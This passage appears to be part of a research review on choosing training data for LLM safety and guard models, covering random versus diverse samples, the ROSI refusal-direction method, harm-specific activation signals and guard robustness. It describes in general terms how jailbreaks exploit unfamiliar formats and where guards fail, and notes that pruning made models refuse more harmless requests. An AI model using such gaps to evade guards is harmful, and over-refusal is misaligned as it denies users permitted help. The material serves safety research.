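If variety beyond the relevant examples often adds little, a small random set might be enough. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The model's F1 score for detecting harm was 0.774 before any guard training, 0.828 after 50 passes through 500 random examples from the WildGuardMix dataset, and 0.841 after training on the full dataset. The 500 examples therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement that the full dataset did.

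This is mainly a test of sample size, though Sreedhar and colleagues present it as a test of whether a guard needs diverse data. A random sample of a varied dataset is also varied. WildGuardMix has 13 types of harm, and if they were equally common, a random sample of 500 harmful examples would contain about 38 of each. Testing diversity would require comparing that sample with a deliberately narrow set of 500, such as one with only privacy violations.

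In a separate experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues tested how much the choice of random examples matters by drawing four random sets of each size and training a guard on each set.

| Random examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation between draws |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Here, 500 examples gave a much lower score than in the first experiment, probably because the guards trained for less time. With the standard five passes, they trained on 2,500 examples, counting repeats, instead of 25,000. Five passes through 5,000 examples also make 25,000, so for the same amount of training, ten times as many distinct examples raised the score by only about 0.01.

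The type of prompt also made little difference. Reasoning guards scored 0.841 when trained on all of WildGuardMix, which has many jailbreaks, and 0.846 when trained on all of Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset with simpler prompts. This comparison is closer to a test of variety, although the two datasets also differ in their categories and labels.

### A safety direction from one pair of prompts

An even smaller sample was enough for a method that changes a model's weights without training it. In Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, the method is called Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). It takes a model's average activation on harmful prompts and subtracts its average on harmless ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a safety direction $\hat s$. ROSI then changes each weight matrix $W$ that feeds into the model's main stream of activations:

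$$W'=W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{T}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average row of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a typical input, the change pushes activations toward refusal.

Abu Shairah and colleagues varied the number of harmful and harmless pairs for one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which originally refused 89.8 percent of 550 harmful test requests from 11 categories. One pair raised this to 99.1 percent, ten pairs to 96.6, fifty to 99.5 and a hundred to 98.6, so adding pairs did not steadily increase refusals. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that one generic refusal gave nearly as useful a safety gradient as a batch of 64 examples.

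The test leaves almost no room for a larger set to do better, and ROSI uses more data than the one pair, since it chooses the layer that supplies the direction using a validation set of harmful and harmless prompts. ROSI also depends on earlier safety training. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried it on four models whose developer had trained them to ignore safety. Without a system prompt instructing the models to refuse harmful requests, ROSI made refusals rarer in three of the four. A single pair can apparently strengthen a distinction the model already makes, which is much easier than teaching it a new one.

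### Why different harms can teach the same thing

Examples of different harms may be redundant because a model uses many of the same weights to respond to them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that let a model write harmful answers once a jailbreak has bypassed its refusals. They gave each weight $W_{ij}$ the score

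$$I(W_{ij})=W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a negative score means that the weight helps to produce the answer. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under strong jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general abilities but refused more harmless requests.

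Orgad and colleagues then chose the weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out prompts that belonged to both. Weights chosen from malware examples also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

If safety training acts on this shared mechanism, a second topic may add little to the first. But Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for refusing are largely separate from those for writing harmful answers, and safety tuning mostly teaches refusal. They also didn't compare training on narrow data with training on varied data.

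The harmful mechanism became easier to separate from general abilities as models went through alignment training, so varied data may add less to models that already have some safety training. This would fit the null result in Egida, where all the models had such training. It would also fit the lead of the best SAE-selected set, which Li and colleagues tested on a model with only general instruction tuning. But the two experiments differ in many other ways.

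### Signals that belong to one kind of harm

The sharing isn't complete. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, measured what remains of a harm category after removing what it has in common with harm in general. For each of 11 categories, they took the average difference in activations between 100 harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. This gave a vector $v_c$ for each category, and a mixed set of pairs gave a general harm direction $\hat g$, scaled to length one. The category's own part is

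$$r_c=v_c-(v_c\cdot\hat g)\,\hat g$$

which is at right angles to the general direction.

They added $r_c$ to a model's activations for a harmless instruction and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If $r_c$ carried only the category's subject matter, the answer should usually have stayed no. For hate and adult content, the answer often changed to yes in all three models. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations, and weak or absent for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. The categories ranked similarly by effect size across the models, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

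This suggests that hate speech and adult content may need examples of their own more than malware and fraud do. But the signals affected refusals differently from judgments of harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate signal raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 points but made the model refuse only 1 percent of them. Adding the part of the signal specific to a category also tended to strengthen the general harm direction in later layers, so the specific and shared signals interact. Park and colleagues tested three models of similar size and didn't train them on different selections of data.

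### Formats outside safety training

A harmful request can also put a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form. Wei and colleagues (2023) described jailbreaks that exploit this through mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand an input from pretraining but may not have learned to refuse harmful requests written that way. Their examples included encoded text and unusual output formats, which worked against leading models of the time. Adding more topics in plain English would not have taught the models to refuse requests in these forms.

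Wei and colleagues distinguish these jailbreaks from ones that exploit competing objectives, where a prompt makes following instructions conflict with staying safe. Training on more varied formats might do little to prevent the second kind.

*UniGuard* (2026) defines a format as one way of presenting a safety case to a guard model. The same case could appear as a conversation or as a log of tool use, and a guard trained on one may receive the other in deployment. Under this definition, a log with a different structure is also a new format, and so is a safety policy absent from the guard's training data.

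These ideas suggest that a new topic may need few training examples, because much of what a model has learned about other harms carries over. A new format or kind of failure may need more, because the model may not connect it with anything it has learned to treat as unsafe.

### Do new formats need more coverage than new topics?

The evidence on topics mostly fits. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard trained on WildGuardMix without four randomly chosen topics. On three of them, it did about as well as a guard trained on the full dataset. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, perhaps because a request to reproduce a song or an article doesn't look dangerous. Copyright violations may differ from the other harms more in the kind of failure than in topic.

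*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its method uses a model trained on harmful examples to help filter fine-tuning data. When those examples included nothing about privacy, the filter still protected models from harmful privacy examples in the fine-tuning data. But the paper compared this filter with ordinary fine-tuning, not with a filter built with privacy examples, so we don't know how much leaving them out weakened the protection, if at all.

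Models can also become safer on rare topics without more examples of them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1 percent of the training prompts. Training with a curriculum, which presents data in planned stages, reduced the rate of harmful answers on these topics from 24.2 to 3.8 percent.

ROSI gives the clearest evidence that a direction can generalize better across topics than across formats. With a direction from 50 pairs, the same Qwen model refused 99.6 percent of plain harmful requests across the 11 categories. But WildJailbreak attacks, which disguise the request, succeeded 61.5 percent of the time, down from 93.7 percent.

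Examples in a new format are not always better than familiar ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues translated their English prompts into Arabic and extracted a second safety direction from the translations. Yi-6B-Chat originally refused 34.6 percent of harmful requests in Arabic. The Arabic direction raised this to 50.9 percent, but the English direction raised it to 77.8 percent. For a small Llama model, the English direction was only slightly better. The models may have represented harm more clearly in English.

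MOOD partly supports the distinction. In the activations of one Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, and guards trained without added data already caught many of them. Tool failures and insecure code lay far from the line, and the same guards caught almost none of them. Adding varied data helped guards catch hidden tool calls, but they still missed 79 percent of those calls and 97 percent of the insecure code.

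A missing format can therefore be a serious gap that general variety doesn't fill. The model may need examples of that particular format, though not necessarily many. Feng and colleagues also tested a detector that flags conversations whose activations lie far from those of safe training data. Combined with a guard, it flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6 percent. This result is about false alarms, so it doesn't show how many examples a model would need to learn to refuse harmful requests in a new format.

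Even among ordinary tasks, the kind of data can matter more than the number of kinds. *HyperSafe* (2026), a method for restoring the safety of fine-tuned models while they run, trains on 18 sources. Leaving out instruction-following data raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05 to 4.88 percent. The rate stayed at 0.15 percent or less when the training left out dialogue, reading tasks, or mathematics and code. Quantity may explain part of the difference, since the instruction-following cut removed six sources and the other cuts removed two or three.

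### Where a random sample is enough

Random sampling should do about as well as diverse selection once the sample is large enough to include the rare kinds of examples that matter. In some instruction-tuning experiments, random sets did worse than targeted ones at small budgets but matched them at larger ones. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, the small advantage of balanced harm categories was smaller with 1,000 safety examples than with 150.

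The budget at which random sampling matches diverse selection depends on the pool. Diverse selection adds little when the pool's makers have already spread their prompts over many harms and tactics. But a random sample also has the pool's faults, which is probably why random examples from BeaverTails made models less safe in Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments.

Random and diverse training sets sometimes do equally well only because the test resembles the training data, so extra variety has little chance to help. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points, and one fell from 64.8 to 24.1 percent. The new prompts may simply have been harder, but the public ones may also have been in the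 guard models' training data.

A diversity score may measure differences that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a pool has 50 topics, and half the prompts on each topic are plain requests while the other half use role-play. A rule that selects one prompt per topic could pick 50 plain requests, whereas a random draw of 50 would include about 25 role-plays. If the test consists of role-play attacks, the random set is probably better. Length can cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the longest safety answers can even weaken a model's safety, and they suggest this is because refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens. If so, a score that rises with length would favour text that teaches the model little about refusing.
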